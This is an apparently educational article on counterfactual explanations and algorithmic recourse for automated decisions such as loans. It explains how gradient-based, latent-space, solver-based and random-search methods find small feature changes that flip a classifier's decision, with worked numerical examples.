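# Counterfactual explanations and algorithmic recourse: how they are generated and how they can be manipulated

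## What is a counterfactual explanation, and when is it called recourse?

A counterfactual explanation states how a person's data would have to differ for an automated decision about them to be reversed. For example, a bank that rejects a loan application might explain that it would have granted the loan if the applicant had earned 16,000 euros more a year. When the applicant can make that change and so reverse the refusal, researchers call this recourse, or algorithmic recourse. Lending is the standard example, but the idea applies equally to hiring, bail and medical decisions. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) lists more than fifty technical papers on the subject, all but a handful from late 2017 or after.

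### A loan model with two features

The systems in question are classifiers, which are functions, usually fitted to past cases, that take a case's features, such as income or age, and return one of a few classes, here "approve" and "refuse". Many classifiers compute a score and compare it with a threshold. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the decision switches. People outside the lender often have only black-box access, meaning they can submit inputs and see outputs but cannot look at the formula. Some explanation software works under the same restriction.

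Take a lender that approves a loan whenever

0.05 × income + 0.4 × years employed − 4 ≥ 0,

with income in thousands of euros a year and employment counted in years with the current employer. An applicant who earns 40 thousand and has 3 years behind her scores 2 + 1.2 − 4 = −0.8, so the lender refuses. On a chart with income on one axis and years on the other, the decision boundary is a straight line and she sits below it. She is 0.8 short. An extra 16 thousand of income would make up the gap, and so would 2 more years of employment, or 8 thousand and 1 year together. Every one of these changes brings her exactly to the boundary, and there are infinitely many more that do.

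An explanation has to pick one, or at most a few. Write x for the applicant's actual features, x′ for a changed version of them, f for the classifier and d(x, x′) for some measure of the distance between the two. The usual rule is to take the x′ that solves

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = the desired output.

The solution x′ is called the counterfactual explanation, and so is the sentence that reports it to the applicant. Karimi and colleagues also require x′ to be a combination of features that occurs in real data. The rest of the definition depends on d, which the rule does not specify.

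### Where the idea comes from

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactual explanations in their current form in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, a 2017 preprint published in a law journal in 2018. They wrote it during a dispute over whether European data protection law gives people a right to an explanation. Most proposals at the time tried to convey a model's inner logic. Wachter and colleagues thought this was nearly hopeless for a lay reader, because even the toy neural network in their demonstration has 941 weights. They suggested telling people which outside facts the decision depended on. In their opening example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have been enough. They argued that such a statement can help someone understand a decision, contest it, or change what they do next, without requiring any knowledge of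 how the model works.

The idea comes from philosophy. David Lewis held in 1973 that "if A were the case, B would be the case" is true when B holds in the closest possible world in which A holds. Wachter and colleagues borrowed the phrase "closest possible world" for the smallest change that yields the desired outcome. They acknowledged that philosophers have never agreed on how to measure closeness between worlds. A program that searches for the smallest change needs a specific distance measure, so whoever writes it has to choose one.

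An early version of the idea in computer science came in 2014, when David Martens and Foster Provost explained why a classifier had labelled a web page as adult content by listing the words whose removal would change the label. Wachter and colleagues considered this work tied to documents and hard to extend to continuous quantities such as income. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) reply in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* that the framework was general all along, though Provost is defending his own work. Both sides have a point. The older method finds which features to change and resets each to a value chosen in advance, such as zero or the average. The 2017 method of Wachter and colleagues also searches for how far each feature has to move, which an applicant short of income would want to know.

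### Causal counterfactuals and feature importances

Economists and medical researchers use "counterfactual" in a different sense, which causes confusion. *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) describes both uses as if-then statements with an untrue "if", but says they differ in which half is unknown. In causal inference, the researcher fixes the "if" (the patient did not take the drug) and estimates the "then", usually as an average over a group. When explaining a classifier's decision, the researcher fixes the "then" (the applicant is approved) and searches for an "if" that suits that individual applicant.

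A counterfactual explanation also describes only the model. The lender's formula shows that 2 more years of employment would raise the applicant's score to zero, but it can't show whether they would make her more likely to repay. *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (2023) points out that a model's prediction is always an effect of its inputs, while the true outcome may cause them or share a cause with them. *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) reports that some researchers therefore decline to call these explanations counterfactuals.

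That seems too strict. Fernández-Loría and colleagues note that the explanations are causal in a narrow sense, which is unusually easy to check by changing the input and running the system again. But the explanations don't account for how features depend on one another. Wachter and colleagues define them with all other variables held constant, and defend this as a deliberate simplification because accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to convey. Under this definition, a pay rise and a change of employer count as unrelated, although changing employer often brings a pay rise.

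A counterfactual explanation also differs from a list of feature importances, the more common output of explanation software. SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods, give each feature a weight for its contribution to the score. If the lender's average applicant earns 50 thousand and has 5 years of employment, SHAP would assign our applicant −0.5 for income and −0.8 for employment. She would learn that her short employment counted against her more than her pay did, but not how much longer she would have to stay employed to be approved.

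Fernández-Loría and colleagues show that the gap can be wider than this. They construct two decision systems with three yes-or-no features, all present in the case at hand. The first system returns a positive decision if either feature 1 or feature 2 is present, and the second requires both. The SHAP weights for the decision are 0.5, 0.5 and 0 in both systems, yet reversing the decision requires removing both features 1 and 2 in the first system and only one of them in the second. When they apply SHAP to the first system's score instead of its decision, feature 3 gets the largest weight (10, against 6 for each of the others), although removing it never changes the decision. These tiny examples were built to make a point, but the reason behind them is general, since a weight on the score does not show where the threshold lies. Fernández-Loría and colleagues do not regard this as a defect of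 SHAP, which its designers never meant for explaining decisions.

### When the change counts as recourse

Wachter and colleagues tried their method on data about American law students, using a neural network that predicts first-year grades from race, earlier grades and law school entrance exam (LSAT) scores. They asked what would have to differ for the network to predict an average grade. For one black student with an LSAT score of 28.0, the answer was a score of 33.5 and being white.

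As an explanation this is informative, because it exposes that the prediction depends on race. (The reverse inference fails, as the authors warn: a counterfactual that leaves race alone does not show that race was irrelevant.) As advice it is useless. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, built their definition around this gap. Recourse for them is the ability of a person to obtain a desired outcome from a fixed model, and they look for an action a that solves

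minimise cost(a; x) subject to f(x + a) = the desired output, with a in A(x).

The new element is A(x), the set of actions open to a person with features x. It excludes changes to immutable features such as age and impossible values such as half a credit card, and it allows a feature like "has a doctorate" to change only from no to yes. If the problem has no solution, this proves that the model offers the person no recourse. A search without A(x) cannot prove this, because it may return a change of age and miss a feasible change.

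Both features in the loan model above can rise, so every refused applicant has recourse in this sense, though the difficulty varies a great deal. Someone with no income and no employment history would need an income of 80 thousand a year, ten years in a job, or some mixture of the two.

Researchers judge a proposed change x′ by several properties. Validity is whether the model gives the desired output at x′. The cost of recourse measures the effort of moving from x to x′, usually as a weighted distance. Sparsity is how few features the change touches. Plausibility is how closely x′ resembles real cases; *RecourseBench* (2026), a framework for comparing methods, measures it as the average distance from x′ to its nearest neighbours in the training data. Actionability is whether the person can make the stated changes, given that some features are fixed and others can change in only one direction.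 Karimi and colleagues distinguish plausibility from actionability with the example of a Middle Eastern doctoral student who is refused a US visa. A student with the same record and a different birthplace is plausible, but this student cannot change his birthplace.

Papers define "recourse" differently. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) says that the specialised literature uses "counterfactuals" and "algorithmic recourse" interchangeably. In *The Effect of Data Poisoning on Counterfactual Explanations*, Artelt, Sharma and colleagues (2024) call a counterfactual recourse whenever it turns an unfavourable outcome into a favourable one. *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (2026) reserves the term for counterfactuals that are feasible, close to the original and sparse, and treats plausibility as desirable but not required. Ustun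 and colleagues use it to mean a change the affected person can carry out. Their definition is the most useful for lending because it lets us say that a refused applicant has received a valid explanation but still has no way to get the loan.

### The choice of distance decides the advice

Income in thousands of euros and employment in years have different units, so the sum of their changes depends on the units chosen. If the lender adds the numbers, 2 more years of employment count as 2 and 16 thousand euros more income counts as 16, so the employment change looks smaller. If employment is measured in months, the same 2 years count as 24, and the income change looks smaller.

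The common remedy is to divide each change by the typical spread of that feature in the data. Wachter and colleagues recommend the median absolute deviation, or MAD: take the median of the feature, work out how far each person lies from it, and take the median of those gaps. Their distance is then

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

the sum running over all features k. A few very rich people in the data hardly affect it, and it tends to produce sparse answers. Let the spread be 10 thousand for income and 2 years for employment. The table gives the cost of five changes, each of which takes the applicant to the boundary, under this sum and under two other common measures.

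| Change | Sum of changes | Straight-line distance | Largest single change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 thousand more income | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 2 more years | **1.00** | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 thousand and 1 year | 1.30 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 4.5 thousand and 1.44 years | 1.17 | **0.85** | 0.72 |
| 6.2 thousand and 1.23 years | 1.23 | 0.87 | **0.62** |

The best answer, in bold, differs for each measure. The model is linear, so each unit of spread in income adds 0.5 points to the score and each unit in employment adds 0.8. The sum of the changes is therefore smallest when only employment changes, which takes 2 more years. Straight-line (Euclidean) distance squares the changes, so one big change counts for more than two moderate ones, and the best answer splits the change between income and employment in the ratio 0.5 to 0.8. The last measure, which *ReasonX* (2026) offers alongside the sum, counts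 only the biggest change, so the best answer moves both features equally.

The smallest change that would get the applicant approved also leaves no margin for error. If she rounds the straight-line advice to 4.5 thousand and 1.4 years, her score is −0.015 and the lender refuses her again.

The choice of distance had a more obvious effect in the law school data. With unscaled squared Euclidean distance, Wachter and colleagues got counterfactuals in which one student's grade average had to go from 2.7 to 8.4 and another's from 3.7 to −1.6. Grades span a much smaller range than exam scores, so even a large change in grades added little to the distance. With the MAD-weighted sum, all five students in their example kept their grades, and the only changes were to exam scores and, for the two black students, race.

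Scaling by spread removes absurdities of this sort, but it does not make the result neutral. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, imagine one lender whose data equate a year on the job with $5,000 of income and a competitor whose data equate it with $10,000. In the loan model, the spreads make a year equivalent to 5 thousand euros. If a second lender uses the same approval formula but its customers' incomes vary twice as much, with a spread of 20 thousand, the 16 thousand of extra income becomes a distance of 0.8, against 1.0 for the 2 extra years on the job. The first lender would then tell a refused applicant that she needed 2 more years on the job, while the second would tell her that she needed 16 thousand more in income.

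A more serious problem is that spread in a data set is a poor measure of effort. Ustun and colleagues instead measure changes by how far they move a person up or down the ranks of the population, which helps somewhat. But distances are also symmetric, as Karimi and colleagues point out, even though spending 500 dollars is easier than saving it. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, concede that the commonly used distance functions, including their own, are ad hoc. According to Artelt and colleagues, many toolboxes default to a p-norm, the family that includes all three measures in the table.

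Barocas and colleagues prefer to tie cost to money, time and effort, which they note vary from person to person. An applicant with an offer of a better-paid job needs different advice from one who is content to wait two years, but the lender cannot tell them apart from its data. In *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, a doctoral thesis from Pisa, Beretta (2026) concludes that no single cost function can serve everyone. One chapter presents an interactive tool in which people change the features themselves, based on what they think they could manage.

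## How do gradient-based methods find a small change that flips the output?

Gradient-based methods start from a candidate x′ and change its features in small steps, each in the direction that reduces a loss fastest. The gradient, a list of the loss's slopes for each feature, gives this direction. The loss is a single number that combines how far the model's output is from the desired one with how far x′ is from the applicant's real data.

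Gradient-based methods need a classifier that returns a number that responds to small changes in the input. A bare "refuse" doesn't show which changes would help, because it stays the same all the way to the decision boundary. The loan model computes a score, and the logistic function f = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) turns it into a value between 0 and 1. The lender approves when the score is at least zero, which is equivalent to f being at least 0.5. Our applicant's score of −0.8 gives f = 0.31.

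### Wachter's algorithm

Wachter and colleagues replace the requirement that x′ must have the desired output with a penalty for missing it. If the desired output is 1, the algorithm minimises

λ(f(x′) − 1)² + d(x, x′),

where d is their MAD-weighted sum of changes. The penalty shrinks as f approaches 1, while the distance grows as x′ moves away from x. The weight λ sets how much distance the search accepts in return for a higher f. The procedure is:

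1. Choose a starting point for x′, commonly x itself, and a small λ.
2. Follow the gradient downhill until the loss stops falling.
3. If the decision at x′ is still a refusal, raise λ and search again.

This search is close to how a neural network learns, except that it adjusts the data instead of the model's weights. Consistent with this, Wachter and colleagues found that any optimiser able to train the classifier worked about equally well. They used Adam, a standard optimiser.

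In the loan model the calculation fits on paper. With the same spreads as before (10 thousand euros and 2 years), one spread of employment adds 1 to the distance and 0.8 to the score. The slope of the logistic function is f(1 − f). Moving along the employment axis therefore reduces the penalty at a rate of

1.6 × λ × f(1 − f)²

per spread. The search keeps adding years while this rate exceeds 1 and stops when it equals 1. The corresponding rate for income is lower, λ × f(1 − f)², because one spread of income adds only 0.5 to the score. Income may move a little at first if λ is large, but it drifts back, and the final answer changes employment alone.

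| λ | Extra years where the search stops | f at that point | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.31 | refuse |
| 4.5 | 1.3 | 0.43 | refuse |
| 5 | 2.0 | 0.50 | approve |
| 8 | 3.6 | 0.65 | approve |

At λ = 4 the search stays at its starting point. The quantity f(1 − f)² is at most 0.148, so the rate peaks at 0.95 and any step would add more distance than it removes in penalty. At λ = 5 the rate falls to 1 at f = 0.5, so the search stops on the boundary, at the smallest sufficient change. At λ = 8 it goes well past the boundary, because the penalty keeps falling as f approaches 1, although the lender requires only 0.5.

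The way a program raises λ therefore affects the advice. A program that starts at 1 and doubles λ after each failure tries 1, 2, 4 and 8, then returns a wait of 3.6 years when 2 years would be enough. Smaller steps avoid most of the excess. The open-source library Alibi instead puts the weight on the distance. It tries a broad range of values, then repeatedly halves the interval to find the largest weight that still meets the target.

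The result also depends on the target score. Seldon's documentation for Alibi gives a default tolerance of 0.05 around the target probability. With a target of 1, our applicant has to reach f = 0.95, which takes 9.4 more years. Wachter and colleagues allow any target. In their diabetes risk example they set it to 0.5, and the counterfactuals they print have a score of 0.51. In the loan model, a target of 0.5 makes the search stop slightly short, because the penalty shrinks as f nears the target. Even at λ = 100 the search stops at 1.75 years, and the lender would refuse her again.

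The search can also overshoot for applicants further from the boundary. Someone with the same income and no employment history has a score of −2 and f = 0.12. The logistic curve is flatter there, so a search starting from x does not move until λ reaches about 6.8. At that value, the penalty carries it to 6.1 years, although 5 would be enough. No single value of λ makes this search stop at 5 years, but a program can get there by lowering λ back to 5 and continuing from the point it has reached.

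Categorical features need separate treatment because gradient steps can give them values that match no category. In the law school data, where race is coded 0 or 1, Wachter and colleagues at first got counterfactuals with a race of 0.3, 0.9 and −1.0. They fixed this by running the search twice, once with race set to 0 and once with it set to 1, and keeping the counterfactual closer to the original data point. This is easy with one yes-or-no feature, but ten such features would need 1,024 runs.

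### DiCE: several counterfactuals at once

A single counterfactual may name the one change that an applicant can't make. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, therefore search for a set of k counterfactuals c₁, …, cₖ together. Their method, DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), minimises

(1/k) Σ loss(f(cᵢ)) + (λ₁/k) Σ d(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K).

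The first two parts serve the same purpose as in Wachter's algorithm, but are averaged over the set. The last part rewards diversity. K is a k × k matrix whose entry for cᵢ and cⱼ is 1 / (1 + d(cᵢ, cⱼ)), and det is its determinant. With two counterfactuals, the determinant is 1 minus the square of the off-diagonal entry, so it is zero when the two are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart.

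Suppose one pair of suggestions offers our applicant 2 more years or 16 thousand more income, and another offers 2 more years or 2.2 more years. DiCE averages the scaled changes over the features instead of summing them, so the distance within the mixed pair is 1.3 and its determinant is 0.81. The years-only pair has a distance of 0.05 and a determinant of 0.09. Mothilal and colleagues chose λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 1 after trying a grid of values. With these weights, the mixed pair has a slightly larger distance penalty (0.33 against 0.26), but its larger diversity reward far outweighs the difference.

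DiCE also changes the penalty. Mothilal and colleagues object that a squared error pushes f towards 1 and so encourages needlessly large changes. They use a hinge loss, max(0, 1 − score), which is zero once the score reaches 1. In the loan model, this loss also helps applicants far from the boundary, because it acts on the raw score and does not flatten out there. But a score of 1 corresponds to f = 0.73, still well inside the approved region. If DiCE searches for a single counterfactual with the weights above, the result for our applicant is 4.5 more years, which is even more than Wachter's algorithm gives at λ = 8 and more than twice the necessary wait. Following the advice would give her a comfortable margin.

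In full, the gradient version of DiCE works as follows:

1. It scales continuous features to lie between 0 and 1, and gives each category its own column with a value between 0 and 1.
2. It places all k candidates at random.
3. It follows the gradient of the joint loss for at most 5,000 steps. An extra penalty makes the columns of each categorical feature sum to 1.
4. It picks the category with the largest value for each of these features.
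5. It resets small changes in continuous features to their original values, one after another, for as long as the decision stays flipped.

The last step is there because the number of changed features moves in whole-number jumps, so gradient descent can't minimize it directly. This step only considers changes below a threshold, which is never more than the feature's MAD. The 4.5-year change above exceeds that limit, so this step would leave it in place.

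DiCE counts any change of category as a distance of 1, so moving from a high-school diploma to a doctorate counts the same as moving from one occupation to another. Users can set weights, allowed ranges and fixed features, and DiCE's output suggests that they should. In census data, a 22-year-old single woman with a high-school education and a service job had a predicted income below $50,000. One of the four counterfactuals DiCE returned for her was to finish professional school, work 57 hours a week and get married. Mothilal and colleagues attribute the suggestion to marry to correlations in the data.

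Researchers still compare new methods with DiCE. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) includes it among its classical baselines.

### Guidance by prototypes

Gradient descent on a classifier can find changes that would not occur in a real person. Wachter and colleagues point out that their search is essentially the same as the one that produces adversarial perturbations, tiny changes that make an image classifier mislabel a picture. The altered pictures seem to lie just outside the space of real images. A loan model can similarly approve an odd combination of features because the training data contained no case like it.

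Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, add a term that pulls the counterfactual towards real cases of the desired class. In their example, a model values a house below £500,000. Adding only bedrooms may raise the prediction above that threshold, and the result may resemble houses in general, but not houses worth more than £500,000, which also have more floor space.

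Their full loss is

c × L_pred + β × L₁ + L₂ + L_AE + L_proto.

L_pred compares the probabilities of the original class and its strongest rival, and stops falling once the rival leads by a set margin. L₁ is the sum of the absolute changes, and L₂ is the sum of the squared changes. L_AE, which is optional, penalises the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which an encoder compresses each case into a few numbers and a decoder reconstructs the case from them. This discourages unusual cases, which the autoencoder reconstructs badly. L_proto is θ times the squared distance between x′ and a prototype, a representative case of another class.

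To find the prototype, the method labels a sample of training cases with the classifier's predictions. It encodes these cases and, for each class, averages the few encodings nearest to the applicant's. The prototype is the nearest of these averages from a class other than the applicant's. Without an encoder, the method can instead use a nearby real case from another class as the prototype, which it finds with a k-d tree, an index for looking up neighbours quickly. The search then minimises the loss and returns the smallest change it tried that flipped the prediction.

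Suppose the nearest approved customer earns 52 thousand and has 6 years of employment. For simplicity, this example uses only L₂ and L_proto, again in units of spread. At θ = 1, the search ends halfway to that customer, at 6 thousand more income and 1.5 more years of employment. The score there is 0.1, so the lender approves. At θ = 0.5, the search ends a third of the way there, with a score of −0.2, so she is still rejected. The prototype gives the search a sensible direction, but someone still has to choose the weights. This counterfactual also changes both features, whereas Wachter's algorithm changed one.

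Van Looveren and Klaise saw the same loss of sparsity on breast cancer data, which record three versions of ten cell nucleus properties, including the mean and the worst value. With a prototype, the search changed more values of the same property. They consider this reasonable, because a rise in the worst radius should normally raise the mean radius too. The prototype also cut the average number of gradient steps from 2,752 to 253, though the test covered only 19 cases.

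They treat categories more carefully than DiCE does. Their method estimates the distance between categories from either the classifier's predictions or the other features, then places the categories along a line. On census data, this put education levels in a natural order, so the search could take a small step from one level to the next.

### Searching in a compressed space

A prototype pulls the search towards one typical case. Latent-space methods go further by restricting the search to points that a generative model can produce. They usually train a variational autoencoder, which learns how features vary together and can generate new, realistic cases. The autoencoder compresses each case into a latent representation, z.

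*Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems* (Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues, 2019) proposes REVISE, which encodes the applicant as a latent vector z and takes gradient steps in z. It uses the familiar loss, which still includes the distance between the decoded features and the applicant's real ones. At each step, REVISE decodes z into ordinary features and runs the classifier on them, stopping when the decision flips.

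Suppose that in the lender's data each extra year of employment goes with 3 thousand more income, and that a single latent number represents both. Increasing that number by the equivalent of one year adds 0.55 to the score, so our applicant reaches the boundary after about 1.45 years, with 4.4 thousand more income. The search can't return 2 more years at unchanged pay or a sudden rise of 16 thousand. This restriction is useful if the pattern reflects how careers develop, but if pay never rises in her job, the advice depends on income she will not get.

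*Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2019) introduces C-CHVAE, which also encodes the applicant but uses no gradient from the classifier. It draws random points from a thin shell around z, decodes them, and runs the classifier on them. If none flips the decision, it tries a wider shell. Otherwise, it returns the one closest to z that does. Immutable features stay fixed and influence which combinations of the other features count as likely. If the search leaves the range of the training data, it stops and reports that it found no counterfactual consistent with the data. This result is weaker than the proof of no recourse that Ustun and colleagues can give for linear models, because random sampling may have missed a counterfactual.

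Pawelczyk and colleagues illustrate the advantage of C-CHVAE with data in three clusters and a classifier that approves any point whose second feature exceeds 6. For points in one of the clusters, older methods increase only that feature and produce counterfactuals in a region with no data, while C-CHVAE produces counterfactuals in a region that contains real cases. C-CHVAE also measures distance between latent representations, so users don't have to define a distance between, say, two occupations by hand.

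The results in both papers show these losses. On two credit data sets, C-CHVAE's suggestions resembled real approved cases more closely than competing methods' suggestions did, but generally required larger shifts in rank within the population. On credit card data, Joshi and colleagues report that REVISE changed a median of 9 features, compared with 2 for the method of Ustun and colleagues. This is probably partly because an autoencoder rarely reproduces its input exactly. If it reconstructs our applicant's income as 42 thousand instead of 40 thousand, her income counts as changed before the search begins.

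Even with a good generative model, a method can produce impossible counterfactuals. For one client, REVISE proposed a most recent bill of 2,060 but a highest bill over the last six months of 1,549. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge the contradiction and suggest that searching over the original features, with explicit constraints, could avoid it. The sparse alternative for the same client was hardly better, since it changed the client's marital status and raised the latest payment from 80 to 6,010, when the latest bill was 2,050.

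### Local optima and the starting point

Gradient descent stops at the bottom of whatever valley it enters. Slack and colleagues call methods that optimise the loss in this way hill-climbing methods, and include Wachter's algorithm, DiCE and prototype guidance. Consider a loss that depends on one feature t:

L(t) = t⁴/4 − t³/3 − t² + 3.

Its slope is t(t − 2)(t + 1), so the curve has a peak at 0 and valleys at −1 and 2. At t = 0.1 the slope is −0.21, so a search starting there moves right and ends at 2. At t = −0.1 the slope is 0.19, so the search moves left and ends at −1. The starting points are 0.2 apart, but the end points are 3 apart. If both valleys lie on the approved side, one applicant has to change t by 0.9 and a nearly identical applicant has to change it by 1.9. In a real search the distance term differs slightly between the two, but the problem remains.

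The loss can have two local minima even in the loan model, whose decision boundary is a straight line. For the applicant with no employment history, at λ = 5, one minimum is at the start and a lower one is at 5 years, with a rise in between. Models with curved boundaries can have many more.

Wachter and colleagues deal with this by running the search from several random starting points and keeping the best result. They also suggest offering the applicant the different end points as a diverse set. But when Mothilal and colleagues used independent random starts to generate ten counterfactuals on bail data, most of the results were duplicates or did not flip the decision, which is one argument for DiCE's joint search. Because the starts are random, two runs for the same person can also give different advice, unless the program uses the same random numbers each time.

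Slack and colleagues also examine starting the search from the average of the approved cases or from x plus random noise. None of these starting points guarantees finding the closest counterfactual. In their toy example, searches from two neighbouring points reach the same local minimum when the model is trained normally, but they also show that a model's owner can deliberately train it so that the searches reach different ones.

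### Which methods need a gradient?

| Method | Does it use the classifier's gradient? | How to run it without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter's algorithm | Yes | Estimate the slopes from extra queries |
| DiCE | In its original form | Random, genetic or k-d tree search |
| Prototype guidance | Optional | Estimate the slopes, or drop L_pred |
| REVISE | Yes | Joshi and colleagues assume a differentiable classifier |
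| C-CHVAE | No | It already samples at random |

With black-box access, a program can estimate each slope by raising a feature slightly, lowering it slightly, and comparing the two outputs. Seldon's Alibi library supports this method. It takes two queries per feature at every step, so 4 for the loan model and 60 for the 30-feature breast cancer data. The plain search needed 2,752 steps on the breast cancer data, so a single explanation would take about 165,000 queries.

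Prototype guidance avoids most of these queries. Because the prototype directs the search, Van Looveren and Klaise can drop L_pred and query the classifier only once per step, to check whether the decision has flipped. On the same data, this version took an average of 182 steps, and so about 182 queries, per explanation, after 550 queries to label the training cases.

Estimated slopes do not help with every model. A decision tree splits the data into boxes and returns the same output everywhere inside a box, so a small change to a feature usually has no effect and the estimated slope is zero. The same happens when a lender discloses its decision but not its score. InterpretML's *Quick introduction to generating counterfactual explanations using DiCE* recommends the library's gradient-free methods for models built with scikit-learn, a toolkit that includes decision trees. These methods sample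 points near the applicant, use a genetic algorithm to produce better candidates from good ones, or search the training data for suitable cases.

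## How do methods work when there is no gradient to follow?

Gradient steps don't suit categorical features, and they fail altogether on decision trees or when a lender reveals only its decisions. They also fail on tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of many decision trees and are among the strongest models for tabular data. Without a gradient, a method can use a solver, try many random changes, search past applicants, or read the thresholds from the trees.

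### Exact solvers

For linear models, Ustun and colleagues write the search as an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The user lists the allowed changes to each feature and the cost of each change. The program then solves

minimise Σ cⱼₖ vⱼₖ subject to Σ wⱼ aⱼₖ vⱼₖ ≥ the points the applicant is short of.

Here aⱼₖ is the k-th allowed change to feature j, cⱼₖ is its cost, and wⱼ is the feature's weight in the score. The switch vⱼₖ is 1 if the answer includes that change and 0 if not. Each feature can have at most one switch set to 1.

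Suppose our applicant is 0.8 points short, and her income can rise by 4, 8, 12 or 16 thousand and her employment by 1, 2 or 3 years. Including "no change" for each, that makes 5 × 4 = 20 combinations. Every 4 thousand adds 0.2 points and counts as a change of 0.4 (in units of spread, as before), and every year adds 0.4 points and counts as a change of 0.5. The smallest sufficient change is 2 more years, which counts as 1.0.

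A person can check 20 combinations by hand, but ten features with 20 options each give about ten trillion. Solvers avoid checking most of them by using branch and bound, which splits the combinations into groups and calculates a lower bound on the cost within each group. Once the solver has found the 2-year answer, it can discard every combination with 12 thousand or more of extra income, because the income alone costs at least 1.2. It can also discard groups in which no combination reaches the threshold. If our applicant could add at most 4 thousand and 1 year, she would gain at most 0.6 points, which is too few to reach the threshold, so the solver would have proved that she has no recourse.

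In Ustun and colleagues' credit-scoring experiments, the commercial solver CPLEX found the optimum, or proved that there was none, in under 0.1 seconds. To get alternatives, their program rules out the combination of features it has just changed and solves again. For our applicant, it would list 2 more years, then 1 more year together with 8 thousand more, then 16 thousand more.

"Optimal" means that no change on the list has a lower value under the chosen cost function. If the list included employment only in three-year steps, the optimal advice would be three more years. The program also requires the score to be a weighted sum. For other models, Ustun and colleagues suggest a linear approximation around the applicant, but then failing to find a change no longer proves that no recourse exists.

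*Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2019) extends exact search to trees, forests and small neural networks. Its method, MACE, rewrites the model as a logical formula. A decision tree becomes a set of alternatives, one per path, such as "income above 45 and years above 3 and approve". The most common type of neural network unit outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, so it becomes two alternatives. MACE adds any restrictions, such as a fixed age, and a limit on the distance from the original input. A satisfiability solver then either finds values that make the whole formula true or proves that none exist.

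Each run of the solver only shows whether a counterfactual exists within a given distance, so MACE repeatedly halves the interval that contains the smallest distance. For our applicant, raising income by 16 thousand gives a counterfactual at a distance of 1.6, so the search can start with the interval from 0 to 1.6.

| Distance limit | Solver's result | The smallest distance is between |
|---|---|---|
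| 0.8 | no counterfactual | 0.8 and 1.6 |
| 1.2 | counterfactual found | 0.8 and 1.2 |
| 1.0 | counterfactual found | 0.8 and 1.0 |
| 0.9 | no counterfactual | 0.9 and 1.0 |
| 0.95 | no counterfactual | 0.95 and 1.0 |

The counterfactual found at a distance of 1.0 is 2 more years, and the last run proves that no counterfactual exists within 0.95. Making the search a hundred times more precise takes only about seven more runs.

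The solver can be very slow. A network with 20 units has about a million (2²⁰) combinations of active and inactive units, and each additional unit doubles that number. The solver can rule out many combinations at once, but in the worst case its running time grows exponentially with the number of units. In tests by Karimi and colleagues, the average time per explanation stayed below 30 seconds for logistic regression and below two minutes for random forests. For a neural network with two hidden layers of ten units, it ranged from one minute to twelve hours, depending on the data, the distance measure and the precision.

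MACE's counterfactuals were much closer to the applicant than those from the other methods tested, by 75% on average on credit card data. But the name "model-agnostic" is misleading. MACE handles many kinds of model, but black-box access is not enough because it needs each model's internals to write the model as a formula.

### Random and evolutionary search

With black-box access, the simplest approach is to try changes and see what happens. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning*, do this systematically with an algorithm called Growing Spheres. It needs neither the model's internals nor any training data:

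1. Draw a fixed number of random points in a small ball around the applicant and query the model on each.
2. If any point flips the decision, halve the radius and repeat, in case a closer one exists.
3. Once the ball contains no such point, draw the same number of points in a thin layer around it, then in the next layer out, until one flips the decision.
4. Take the closest point that flips it.
5. Reset the smallest remaining change to its original value, and repeat for as long as the decision stays flipped.

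Laugel and colleagues draw 10,000 points per layer and make each layer 0.001 thick. Our applicant's straight-line distance from the decision boundary is 0.85. With their settings, and distances in units of spread, the search would go through about 850 layers and make 8.5 million queries to explain one refusal. Layers 0.1 thick would cut this to 90,000 queries but give a less exact answer.

The search would end near the point with 4.5 thousand more income and 1.44 more years. Step 5 then tries to undo the income change, the smaller of the two in units of spread. Without that change the lender refuses her again, so the algorithm stops and still advises changing both features, although 2 more years alone would have been enough. *Overlap Number of Balls Model-Agnostic CounterFactuals (ONB-MACF)* (2024) reports the same weakness on heart disease and Titanic passenger data, where Growing Spheres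 usually changed most of the features it was allowed to change. Laugel and colleagues had better results with a random forest that predicts the popularity of news articles. For 80% of the articles, the method changed 9 or fewer of the 58 features. Many small changes don't affect a forest's prediction, so step 5 probably succeeds more often than with a linear score.

Random sampling also becomes less efficient as features are added. With two features, a fair share of the points lie roughly in the direction of the boundary, but with 58, hardly any do. If the boundary is flat, the first point found across it will typically be more than one and a half times as far away as the nearest point on the boundary.

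Genetic algorithms use the candidates they have already found to produce better ones. *CERTIFAI* (Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh, 2019) starts with random points that flip the decision. In each generation, it selects the candidates closest to the applicant, changes some feature values at random (mutation), swaps values between pairs of candidates (crossover), and then discards every candidate that no longer flips the decision.

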